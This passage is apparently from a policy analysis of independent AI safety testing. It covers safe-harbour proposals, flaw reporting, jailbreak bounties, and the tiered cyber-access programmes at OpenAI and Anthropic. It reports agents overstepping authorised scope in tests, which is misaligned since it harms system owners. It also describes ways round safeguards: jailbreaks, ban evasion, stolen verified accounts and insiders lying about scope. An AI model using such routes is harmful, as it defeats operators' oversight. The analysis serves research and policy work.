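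In return, the researcher tests only the systems the company has put in scope, promptly reports what she finds, and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she comes across other people's data, she stops, reports it and deletes her copies.

### Who would judge good faith

Longpre and colleagues would judge researchers after the testing, by how they conducted it. A company could still sue someone it thought was a fraud, and she would then have to justify her actions in court. They think the most important condition is that the company must not decide alone whether she acted in good faith.

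Courts are too slow to help much with account bans, and the proposal offers two alternatives. In one, universities, government bodies or nonprofits would vouch for researchers in advance. Each institution would choose the researchers, receive traceable access keys for them, and be responsible for any misuse. Longpre and colleagues suggest a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government programme that already distributes AI companies' computing credits to researchers. Meta had used the University of Michigan as a similar intermediary for research on its social media data.

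Making the institution answer for misuse gives it a reason to check people properly, but it probably also gives a nervous university a reason to turn away anyone whose project sounds alarming. The paper also warns that a company could accept only a handful of partners or leave out its critics.

The other route is review after a suspension. Their sketch combines it with registration beforehand:

1. The researcher registers her affiliation, her access key, the forbidden topics she means to test, and a timeline.
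2. If the company's systems flag an account, the company looks for a registration. If there is none, it can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, the company checks whether she belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the violations match her plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.
4. If it still has concerns, it can suspend her and send its reasons to the institution or to her supervisor.
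5. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, under published criteria and a fair timetable, for example 30 days.

This is much narrower than the principle behind it, which is that protection should depend on how people behave and not on who they are. A hobbyist with no institution fails the check at step 3 however careful she has been. Organisations with a record of trusted research, such as EleutherAI and Masakhane, would count alongside universities, which helps their members. Everyone else would have to rely on the appeal, and a 30-day appeal could easily outlast a project.

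### The evidence in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief on their paper, reports that none offered comprehensive protection. The safe harbours at Anthropic and Meta covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised account access. Only Google and Inflection gave users a real explanation when they blocked a request, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

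OpenAI came closest to a full legal safe harbour. In response to an early draft of the proposal, it extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the published proposal described the scope as still ambiguous.

There is less evidence of what companies have actually done to researchers than of what their policies allow. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check whether a given suspension affected careful research or something less defensible.

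The only case the paper describes involves Midjourney. The artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's 23 authors, showed that the company's image generator would reproduce copyrighted film images. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. Lost subscriptions can soon add up to hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney was one of the three companies with some sign of an appeals process, which suggests that having a process on paper gives testers little assurance.

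These cases show that four companies suspended testers, but not how often, because nobody knows how many people were doing this kind of testing. Twenty suspensions would be a serious deterrent if there were 200 testers, but nearly negligible if there were 20,000. The cases also don't show motive, since an automated system that reacts to forbidden text will suspend a tester even if nobody at the company wants to silence her.

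Longpre and colleagues also collected impressions from other researchers. Some had picked tamer attacks than they would have liked, or tested text instead of more provocative images. Others shared findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish. Longpre and colleagues admit that this sample is skewed because it leaves out everyone whom the risk had deterred altogether. That omission would make the problem look smaller than it is. However, they also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and that a large share of the research concerned OpenAI's models anyway. Much of the rest concerned Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and run on their own machines without risking suspension. They may have chosen it for that reason, though a downloaded model also let them study its inner workings.

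Legal threats were also real. OpenAI had tried to get a copyright suit by the *New York Times* dismissed, partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. But a newspaper suing for damages is an unusual tester, so the case is weak evidence of the risk to an academic.

### From protection to flaw reports

Researchers who feel safe testing AI models still need somewhere to report the flaws they find. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) present a follow-up paper on this problem by 34 authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel report that many researchers never disclose the flaws they discover, and that others tell only one developer even though the same flaw affects several. They call such flaws transferable, because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards will often work on another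 company's model too.

They propose a standard report form with fields for the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. For harmful output, they recommend that testers also report how often it appears, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safety training) that works in three of 100 attempts needs a different response from one that works in 60.

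The reports would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send them to every affected developer, host, app maker and government agency, and release them to the public after a delay. The Center would act as an intermediary between testers and companies, as NASA does between pilots and the FAA, and experience in aviation gives some reason to expect that this would encourage reporting. Longpre and Appel also want companies to accept anonymous reports, though a company could still identify a tester from its logs.

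Longpre and Appel's safe harbour gives the researcher the benefit of the doubt, unlike the Justice Department's charging policy. If there is no evidence that a researcher broke the rules of engagement, the company should commit to taking no legal action. But this promise is mainly about lawsuits, and Longpre and Appel do not repeat the demand that companies leave accounts open.

### HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor

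In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a version of the legal promise that any company could adopt. It accompanies the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which HackerOne introduced in 2022 for research on conventional software.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith AI research as using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The researcher must plan the work to avoid harm and use the findings primarily for security or safety. The addition of "unintended outcome" is important because it covers tests for bias, which the Justice Department's policy probably leaves out. The definition also omits that policy's restrictive word "solely". Holding back findings until someone pays, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competing product may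 count against the researcher.

An adopting company makes three promises about research on its own systems:

- It exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage rules that would get in the way.
- It will not sue the researcher or report her, even if she bypassed technical protections on a system in scope.
- If someone else takes legal action against her and she asks for help, it will take steps to make known that she acted in good faith, as far as it has the information.

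The last of these is weaker than it may sound. The company offers to vouch for her but not to pay her lawyers. It also can't stop the lawsuit, and it tells researchers plainly that its statement doesn't bind third parties. The promise not to report her goes further than the 2024 proposal, which had no such clause.

The statement does not mention account bans. The exemption from the terms of service may protect accounts indirectly, because a company would struggle to justify a ban for breaking a rule it had waived. A researcher could use that argument in an appeal, but it would be much weaker if the company had kept a right to close accounts without giving a reason.

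In guidance that goes further than the statement, HackerOne tells its customers not to decide unilaterally whether research was in good faith and not to withdraw the protection retroactively. New programmes get the Gold Standard by default, but a company has to switch the AI version on. After that, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, which makes it harder for a company to drop the promise on impulse. Neither version changes a programme's scope, so a company could display the AI badge while accepting reports only about its website.

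It is much less clear who has adopted it. HackerOne's announcement lists well-known customers, including Anthropic and Goldman Sachs, but names no adopters, and buying HackerOne's services doesn't mean accepting this promise. HackerOne's record for a disclosure programme that Anthropic closed in May (Anthropic, 2026) marks the Gold Standard as in force and leaves the AI field blank, which doesn't mean that Anthropic refused. Even a programme with the Gold Standard badge may give researchers little certainty, because Anthropic's policy in the same record reserved "final and sole discretion" over good faith, which HackerOne advises against.

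### What developers promise

The table compares developers' published promises at the dates given. The entries for Google, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney come from the 2024 comparison, so they may be out of date.

| Developer and date | Flaws covered | Protection | Approval beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, bug bounty, July 2024 | Security bugs, plus "model issues research" that follows the policy | Safe harbour, which Longpre and colleagues class as legal | Research must follow the bounty rules |
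| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of bans; not jailbreaks | Rewards; the announcement has no promise about lawsuits or bans | Researchers apply through the programme; separate applications for private jailbreak campaigns |
| Anthropic, bug bounty, May 2026 | Security bugs only | Lawsuits only, "in our sole determination" | No, but testers must use a HackerOne email address |
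| Anthropic, model safety bounty, March 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that yield detailed information on biological threats | Permission to test a special copy of the model; no stated promise about lawsuits or bans | Yes, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, March 2024 | Security bugs | Unclear: the comparison shows no safe harbour, but the paper's text credits Google with one | None noted |
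| Meta, March 2024 | Security and privacy flaws, including leaks of Llama 2's training data | Lawsuits only, at Meta's sole discretion | None noted; researchers could run Llama 2 themselves |
| Cohere, March 2024 | Stress tests and attacks, if the tester reports harmful output immediately | Permission, with no explicit legal promise | None noted |
| Inflection and Midjourney, March 2024 | None | None | Not applicable |

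No company in the table expressly promises to leave a good-faith tester's account open. IBM, which is not in the table, also follows the older model. Its safe harbour defines good faith as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability" (IBM, 2025).

Since 2024, companies have started paying for some reports of harmful behaviour. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal programme for this in August 2024, when Anthropic began testing one. By March 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of prompts. Accepted testers get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live safeguards, and a set of harmful biology questions to try on it. In return, they may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent,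 even after Anthropic has fixed it.

OpenAI has also separated the two kinds of testing. OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to reports of abuse and of hijacked agents, where an attacker's text takes over someone else's AI assistant. A hijack must work at least half the time to qualify. The program excludes jailbreaks, apart from occasional private campaigns. One category covers ways to evade a ban, and a tester trying such a method looks just like a banned user coming back.

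The rules are unclear for someone who finds a jailbreak without joining either company's programme. OpenAI's 2024 safe harbour covers research on model issues, but its 2026 usage policy forbids unsolicited safety testing. By June 2026 OpenAI was telling people on a help page that its disclosure policy explains how to request authorisation for testing. Requesting it is probably the safest way to resolve the conflict.

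Anthropic invites anyone to email it about jailbreaks but excludes them from its public bounty, and its safe harbour covers only research done "in accordance with this Policy". Under the same policy, vulnerabilities that security researchers have already disclosed stay under the old rules if Anthropic changes them, much as a marker fixes the leniency terms for a cartel member.

### A tester who loses her account

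Suppose a software engineer with no university or nonprofit affiliation finds a prompt that gets a hosted model to explain how to spread a pathogen. She tries it 40 times to see how reliably it works. On Monday evening she emails the company her method and results. On Tuesday an automated system closes her account, and she loses access to months of unrelated work.

A promise not to sue does not help the tester, because nobody has sued her. The Justice Department's policy does not help her either. If the company were Anthropic, she would have reported at its invitation, but with no assurance about her account.

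Prior approval would have helped the tester most. In Anthropic's model safety programme, she would have run the same prompts on a copy of the model set aside for testing, and the company would have expected them. But she would have given up the right to publish, and she would have had to apply before she knew she had anything to report, which people who stumble on a flaw can't do.

HackerOne's statement would give her an argument if the company had adopted it and put model behaviour in scope. The company would then have waived the rule she broke, so it would need another ground for the ban.

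The technical safe harbour proposed in 2024 includes the remedy the researcher wants, which is reinstatement. The company could still suspend her for not registering, and it could point out that she belongs to no recognised institution. But she could appeal, ideally to someone independent, and the company would have promised to restore accounts it had penalised for good-faith research.

Her email would be her best evidence in that appeal. She sent it before the ban, so she can't have invented it as an excuse, just as a pilot's stamped strip proves that she reported in time. The same email sent after the ban would have been much weaker evidence. A company could avoid many of these disputes by checking its safety inbox before making a ban permanent.

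The 40 attempts could count against her. Under Anthropic's rules for security research, testers should not exploit a flaw beyond what they need to prove it exists, and a reviewer might apply the same principle here and ask why one or two answers weren't enough. But Longpre and Appel want reports to state how often harmful output appears, and she can't measure that without producing more of it. A company that wants such figures should say how many attempts it will allow.

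### Does a technical safe harbour give misusers cover?

One worry is that people who want dangerous answers will call themselves testers. The authors reply that an impostor would gain nothing, because protection depends on obeying the law and strict disclosure rules, and someone judges afterwards whether the tester did so. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of them add that the present rules may favour attackers by discouraging honest people from investigating weaknesses that attackers already exploit.

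The reply works well for lawsuits, because a company that discovers a fraud can still sue, and the delay does it little harm. But banning an account also prevents the next dangerous answer. If the company holds off while it investigates, an impostor can keep using the model, and the company can't take back what he has learned even if it later finds bad faith.

The disclosure rules also separate good-faith testers from impostors less well in AI testing than in ordinary hacking, where an impostor who obeys the rules has little left to gain. Someone who gets a model to give him instructions for a weapon and then reports the jailbreak still has the instructions. The rules would make him lose the jailbreak, which matters only if he needs many answers.

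Klyman and colleagues answer more boldly that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", since foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That seems too strong. Longpre and Appel, one of whom also co-wrote the Klyman paper, warn that disclosing a transferable flaw before it is fixed can increase the risk. The 2024 paper was more careful, judging that the benefits would outweigh any misuse but that the trade-off deserved more empirical study.

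In practice, their own sketch gives impostors very little cover, because it leaves the model's refusals in place and lets a company suspend any unregistered account at once, and a registered one if it still has doubts. The objection is strong only against a stricter version that barred suspension until a review was over. Even then, the danger depends on the subject. A test for sexist advice or political bias produces nothing worth stealing, so a company could protect anyone who runs one. The case for requiring approval beforehand is much stronger when a test seeks detailed help with biological weapons.

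### Should companies choose their own testers?

AI companies already choose people to test their models, and they have decent reasons to do so. They can check these testers' backgrounds, pay them, give them deeper access, and keep a dangerous method quiet until the flaw it exploits is fixed. Testers the company hasn't chosen also vary in skill, and someone has to sort through their reports.

Longpre and colleagues object that a company which picks its testers can favour people who share its values. They describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes, while others never heard back. That evidence is informal, and rejected applicants often suspect favouritism. Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement supports the objection better, because it lets the company decide whether the public ever hears about a jailbreak. Its chosen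 testers can therefore improve the model without being able to tell anyone how safe it is.

Company-chosen testers also have limited capacity. Johnson reports that OpenAI commissions work from its network of outside testers as it sees fit, and that some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Uninvited researchers have found important flaws, including safeguards that fail in less common languages and ways to remove a model's safety training through the company's own customisation tools, but we don't know what a larger group of chosen testers would have found.

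The proposed alternative would still involve gatekeeping, since universities would decide whom to vouch for and companies would have a say in which universities qualify. But it would spread the decision among more people, most of whom don't profit from the model. Companies could combine the two approaches by keeping hand-picked testers for the most hazardous work and protecting everyone else who follows published rules.

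It is doubtful that they will do so voluntarily. Leading AI companies pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. A year later, Klyman and colleagues wrote that some companies liked the idea of a safe harbour, but that several had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to add protection for AI research to the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, whose safe harbour covered social media research and probably left out the main AI platforms. A statute could stop a company from suing, but to help the engineer in the example, it would also have to specify when the company must give her account back.

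## OpenAI's Daybreak programme for verified cyber defenders

OpenAI's Daybreak is a trusted access programme that checks people before giving them access, whereas the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed would mostly judge people by how they had used a model. OpenAI has changed the programme's tiers, models and entry requirements several times since February 2026, usually when releasing a more capable model.

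### From the February pilot to Blue and Red

OpenAI launched the pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February together with GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could go through an automated identity check, and security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI told users whose work had triggered the new safeguards and been rerouted to a weaker model that they could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the pilot. It conceded that joining would not suit everyone, and it planned to move most checks from whole accounts to single requests. By June that move was incomplete, and a run of risky-looking requests could still slow down everything an account sent.

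In April OpenAI said it was opening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could, for example, check a compiled program for malware without its source code. In May, when it announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI said that individuals using the most permissive models would need stronger login security from 1 June. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resisted phishing.

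OpenAI introduced the present tiers on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue offered general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level guardrails, which operate outside the model to screen requests. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to find unknown flaws, build attacks from them and refuse less often.

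Three days earlier OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber was one level below, at "High". The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* pointed out that the framework governs how capable a model is, not who gets to use it. That distinction has mattered more since November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates as Critical, to selected Red customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The checks on users therefore have to prevent misuse at a level of capability that had been reason enough to delay Astra three months before.

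By 30 November, OpenAI listed these combinations:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
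| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Only for customers who already had it |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue access has not kept up with newer models. In August, Blue loosened the safeguards on a frontier model, but in late November users with only Blue access still had standard safeguards on five newer ones. In mid-November, OpenAI said it was working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Two weeks later, only Blue users in Red-approved organisations had them.

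### One application, step by step

Take a bank whose security team wants Daybreak Red to test the bank's own payment servers.

1. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it.
2. The bank identifies itself, describes its security capabilities and names the OpenAI workspace it expects to use. OpenAI may ask for further evidence of identity, which for an organisation it may handle through its own intake process and not through a check on each employee.
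3. The bank states its purpose by describing the defensive work it wants to do. Under OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, applicants must be willing to answer more questions even after they have access.
4. It agrees to the Cyber Abuse Policy and makes legal attestations, which OpenAI lists among its access controls.
5. OpenAI reviews the application. Buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee approval.
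6. An administrator switches Daybreak on for chosen roles, or for a named project if the bank's own software calls the model.
7. The employee turns it on for her request.

GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval, and software that calls it has to connect from an internet address on an approved list.

A freelance researcher applying for Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, OpenAI's stricter login setting, before she can begin the identity check. She also needs a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves she is the one signing in. A passkey (a login credential that replaces a password) on her phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify, because the credential must be impossible to copy off the key. OpenAI announced that this requirement would start on 1 September and later gave existing users until 1 October.

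The security rules can shut out honest users too. Someone who turns off the stricter login setting can lose her Daybreak approval and then has to verify her identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. If she loses her only key, she can start recovering the account with a saved recovery code, but she has to wait 48 hours. A spare key would avoid that delay, which matters most during a break-in. If she loses every sign-in method and every recovery code, she may lose the account permanently.

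### Why access starts switched off and stays inside the organisation

The bank's staff do not automatically get reduced refusals when OpenAI approves the bank. OpenAI leaves the setting off and tells administrators to keep it off in the workspace's default settings and turn it on only for the intended role. This seems to be because OpenAI has vetted the bank and its security work, but not every employee with a ChatGPT login. A thief who steals a cashier's password therefore gets a model with ordinary safeguards.

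The per-request switch also keeps a security engineer's unrelated work under those safeguards. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that a model pursues something its user did not intend. An AI agent tidying up old files does not need to be more willing to get round access controls.

Customers are a harder problem than cashiers because the bank may know almost nothing about them. If the bank built Daybreak into a public chatbot, anyone could send requests under its approval. OpenAI said in April that it may have less visibility into the user, the environment and the purpose when access runs through a third-party platform. OpenAI therefore bars resale, customer-facing use and access for outsiders.

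OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes one official way round this, in which approved partners, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, may use the models in their security products and client work. The partner keeps control of the underlying model and works with the client to define the limits of each engagement. The client can therefore get a list of flaws without access to a tool that could find flaws in other people's systems.

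The rules are less clear for a small penetration-testing firm outside the partner programme. OpenAI lets users test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, but it also says that Daybreak is for internal use and not for customers. Most likely the firm may use the model to test a client's server but may not let the client operate the model. A cautious tester could still reasonably read the internal-use rule as forbidding any use of Daybreak in client work.

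### What the completion test measures

OpenAI built an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, to measure how often its models would carry out requests for advanced attack techniques. The requests included chaining exploits, bypassing logins and giving an ordinary account administrator powers.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Red | 95.0% |
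| GPT-5.5-Cyber, through Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, through Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |

These figures measure how often a model answers, not whether OpenAI has correctly sorted defenders from attackers. A model that complied with every request, including those from criminals, would score 100%. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a tool to bypass the prompts that protect stored passwords on a Mac and to decrypt the browser's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester might want such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take, but an intruder could use it to steal the passwords and cookies.

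To test how well OpenAI separates defenders from likely misusers, we would need to know how many of the people it approved later misused the models, and how many of those it rejected were genuine defenders. OpenAI's announcements of the programme give neither number. The second would be difficult to collect because rejected defenders may go elsewhere, but OpenAI could have outside experts re-examine a sample of rejections.

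Blue's 2.0% result shows that removing the outside filters hardly helps with these requests, because Sol's own training still makes it refuse. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with the other work OpenAI recommends it for, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was not always better when both models answered. It did worse than Sol on one internal test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to shorter and less detailed reports. Sol with Blue also did best on the standard version of a test of building attacks on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

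In August, Red mostly gave users a model that refused less, but with GPT-6 Cyber it also gives them a more capable one. The new model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI also says that the new model beats Astra on most security tasks, including those that Astra attempts. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it completed 95% of the tasks on another test, while Astra with Blue refused them all. An attacker who gets into Red despite the checks therefore gains more than he would have in August. This raises *vM* in the earlier formal model, so OpenAI needs a heavier penalty or more accurate checks to deter him.

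### What the terms threaten and promise

The Cyber Abuse Policy forbids using OpenAI's services to compromise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The ban includes dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Any one of these three conditions is enough, so testing a system without permission breaks the policy even if the tester means well.

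Of the grounds for sanction, exceeding authorisation is the one that should worry careful testers, because a tester's agent can stray from her client's server without her meaning it to. Unlike the FAA's waiver for pilots, the policy wording OpenAI gives makes no exception for inadvertent violations. Better-behaved models make such accidents less likely. In a test with an out-of-scope service as bait and no special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber left the bait alone 94.49% of the time and GPT-6 Cyber 99.93%, which is about 55 oversteps per 1,000 runs compared with fewer than one. These are OpenAI's own laboratory figures, and real networks have less clearly marked boundaries.

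Approved users can still have requests blocked, slowed or sent to a weaker model, and they can lose access to Daybreak. OpenAI's ordinary usage policies, including all their sanctions, also still apply.

OpenAI promises much less. Daybreak loosens safeguards but does not provide a technical safe harbour. It reduces refusals on the listed models, though some safeguards remain even in Red. OpenAI's programme announcements and help pages do not promise users protection from suspension for approved work or offer them a neutral judge. OpenAI invites users to contact Support when it blocks a clearly defensive request, but Support can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

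Approval probably reduces a defender's risk of suspension, since fewer of her requests should set off the filters. But she can't plan around this benefit, because OpenAI hasn't promised it and doesn't say whether a request that sets off one of the remaining safeguards counts against an approved account.

OpenAI could promise that a person will review an approved user's Daybreak requests before it suspends the account over them. This would take fairly little extra work, because users already mark their sensitive requests by turning Daybreak on. For GPT-6 Cyber, where any delay could be dangerous, OpenAI could pause access first and do the review afterwards.

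### Is identity the right gate?

OpenAI argues for identity checks partly because it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers objective criteria that it can increasingly automate. This is a fair point, because researchers had complained to Longpre and colleagues that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its earlier testing programmes, and an automated check would ignore such connections. Identity checks also make bans harder to evade.

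Max Justicz's experience shows the benefit of this approach. He is the technology chief of a robotics start-up and does security work as a hobby, so a programme limited to accredited professionals would probably have excluded him. Using GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue, he found a severe flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that the search took two hours. Justicz reported the flaw to the Debian Project, which maintains the software and issued a fix.

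He also illustrates the weakness, because he says he only had to upload a photo of his driver's licence to join, and OpenAI can learn almost nothing about his plans from that. OpenAI replies that its membership requirements "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work together with its other safeguards. This is reasonable, but much of the protection must then come from monitoring people after they join.

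The privacy objection is strongest against monitoring, since security firms handle confidential client material. In April OpenAI warned that permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, under which it does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. It has since softened that position, and projects with zero data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber if they set up a safeguard that OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. Customers can also still opt out of having their Daybreak use train OpenAI's models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). These options do not help a researcher who objects to handing over identity documents.

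Individuals have a stronger complaint about Red. In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had access as exceptions. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders, and it told TechCrunch that it wants to bring advanced security research to independent researchers and open-source maintainers. For now, an independent researcher who needs a working exploit to convince a sceptical software maker can apply only for Blue, which completed 2.0% of the advanced requests.

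There is a decent argument for the restriction, since an organisation can supervise its staff and has more to lose from a ban than an individual, and the best model in Red is now a Critical one. But the restriction is hard to reconcile with the April principle of serving legitimate defenders "large and small", and a registered company is not always more trustworthy than a person who has been reporting flaws for ten years. OpenAI could admit such people on their record, though this would require some of the manual judgement it wants to avoid.

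OpenAI's trusted access for biological research depends on the applicant's institution. In June, OpenAI said that "eligible researchers at approved organizations" might be able to apply, whereas security professionals could apply for the cyber programme as individuals. An independent biologist therefore seems unable to get even the lower level of access available to an independent security researcher. The rule may be stricter because protecting people against a new pathogen takes much longer than patching a software flaw. Universities and companies also often have biosafety staff who can review a project before it begins. Biologists without approval face the same account-wide checks as security workers, and when OpenAI blocks their requests, it advises them to focus on safety or prevention and leave out unnecessary procedural detail.

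Some defenders object to the limits on Blue as well. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, many had met high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. Fernholz reports that they worry attackers can meanwhile use open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the safeguards removed. Justicz also thought that OpenAI had recently made Blue worse at finding flaws. The tier table doesn't show whether he is right about Sol, but it confirms that Blue leaves the safeguards on the newest models in place. Attackers' access to open-weight models is a good reason not to refuse routine defensive work, but a weaker reason to widen access to GPT-6 Cyber unless a downloadable model can do the same things.

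Cost also excludes people. Justicz spent about $5,000 to find several exploitable flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, but this is for people who protect essential services, so a hobbyist might not qualify.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

Identity checks make a verified account worth stealing, because whoever controls it is treated as its verified owner. OpenAI's hardware-key rule protects well against phishing, in which a thief tricks someone into typing a password into a fake page. It is less effective against malware on a laptop where the user has already signed in. It also does not protect an API key, the secret code that a company's software uses in place of a login and that programmers sometimes publish by accident. The list of approved internet addresses protects against misuse of a leaked key, but OpenAI's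 help pages mention it only for GPT-6 Cyber.

The May rules let organisations attest that they used phishing-resistant logins, while individuals had to use OpenAI's own setting. This makes organisations easier to attack in one respect, because a false or outdated attestation could leave an entire security team exposed to phishing. If a thief took over an honest employee's account, she would also come under suspicion for whatever the thief did in her name, which is one more reason for OpenAI to hear from her before it makes a ban permanent.

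An insider can attack a competitor without stealing an account. A bank's penetration tester, for example, has a real name, a real employer and a real reason to ask for exploits. The administrator can limit how many people have this access, and Help Net Security lists monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation among the safeguards on GPT-6 Cyber. But that monitoring requires some record of what the user has permission to test. If the tester says the competitor's server belongs to the bank, a model that stays within the stated scope will still attack the competitor.

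Another OpenAI product, Daybreak Red Team, restricts the target instead of the user. It uses AI agents to test web applications and, despite its name, is separate from the Red tier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) reports that the agents work in isolated environments and that a review system called Guardian controls which applications they can reach. If someone other than the tester had to confirm who owns each application, the insider's lie would no longer be enough. But she could still develop the attack on a rented copy of the competitor's server, which would pass any ownership check.

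## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is a trusted access programme like Daybreak, but Anthropic specifies in more detail what evidence applicants need to supply. Because the requirements are public, we can assess whether each one would stop misusers or mainly hinder defenders.

### The blocks that came with Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced safeguards with its Claude Opus 4.7 model to detect and block risky cyber requests in real time. The verification programme began at about the same time, since CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic had run it for six months by October.

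Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides what the company blocks into two categories. Prohibited use covers activities that are almost always malicious, such as stealing data in bulk or writing ransomware. Anthropic blocks these even for users approved through the programme. High-risk dual use covers work with a real defensive purpose, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building attack tools. Anthropic blocks this by default but allows it for approved users.

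The division makes sense if nearly everyone who asks for ransomware is a criminal, because refusing them all would then block few legitimate users. The people who ask for exploits are a much more mixed group.

At first the checks were light. The original application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, let users request a "safeguards adjustment", and the company aimed to reply within two business days. One reply that a recipient posted online, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), lifted the default block on dual-use work such as basic penetration testing, but only for a single organisation ID. A colleague using an account with a different organisation ID would still have been blocked.

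### From one level of access to three

On 6 October Anthropic merged the programme with Project Glasswing, which had given selected organisations access to the Mythos family, Anthropic's models most capable at cyber tasks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced three tiers to replace the single level of access. The table lists the terms from the programme's current help page.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
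|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
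| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |
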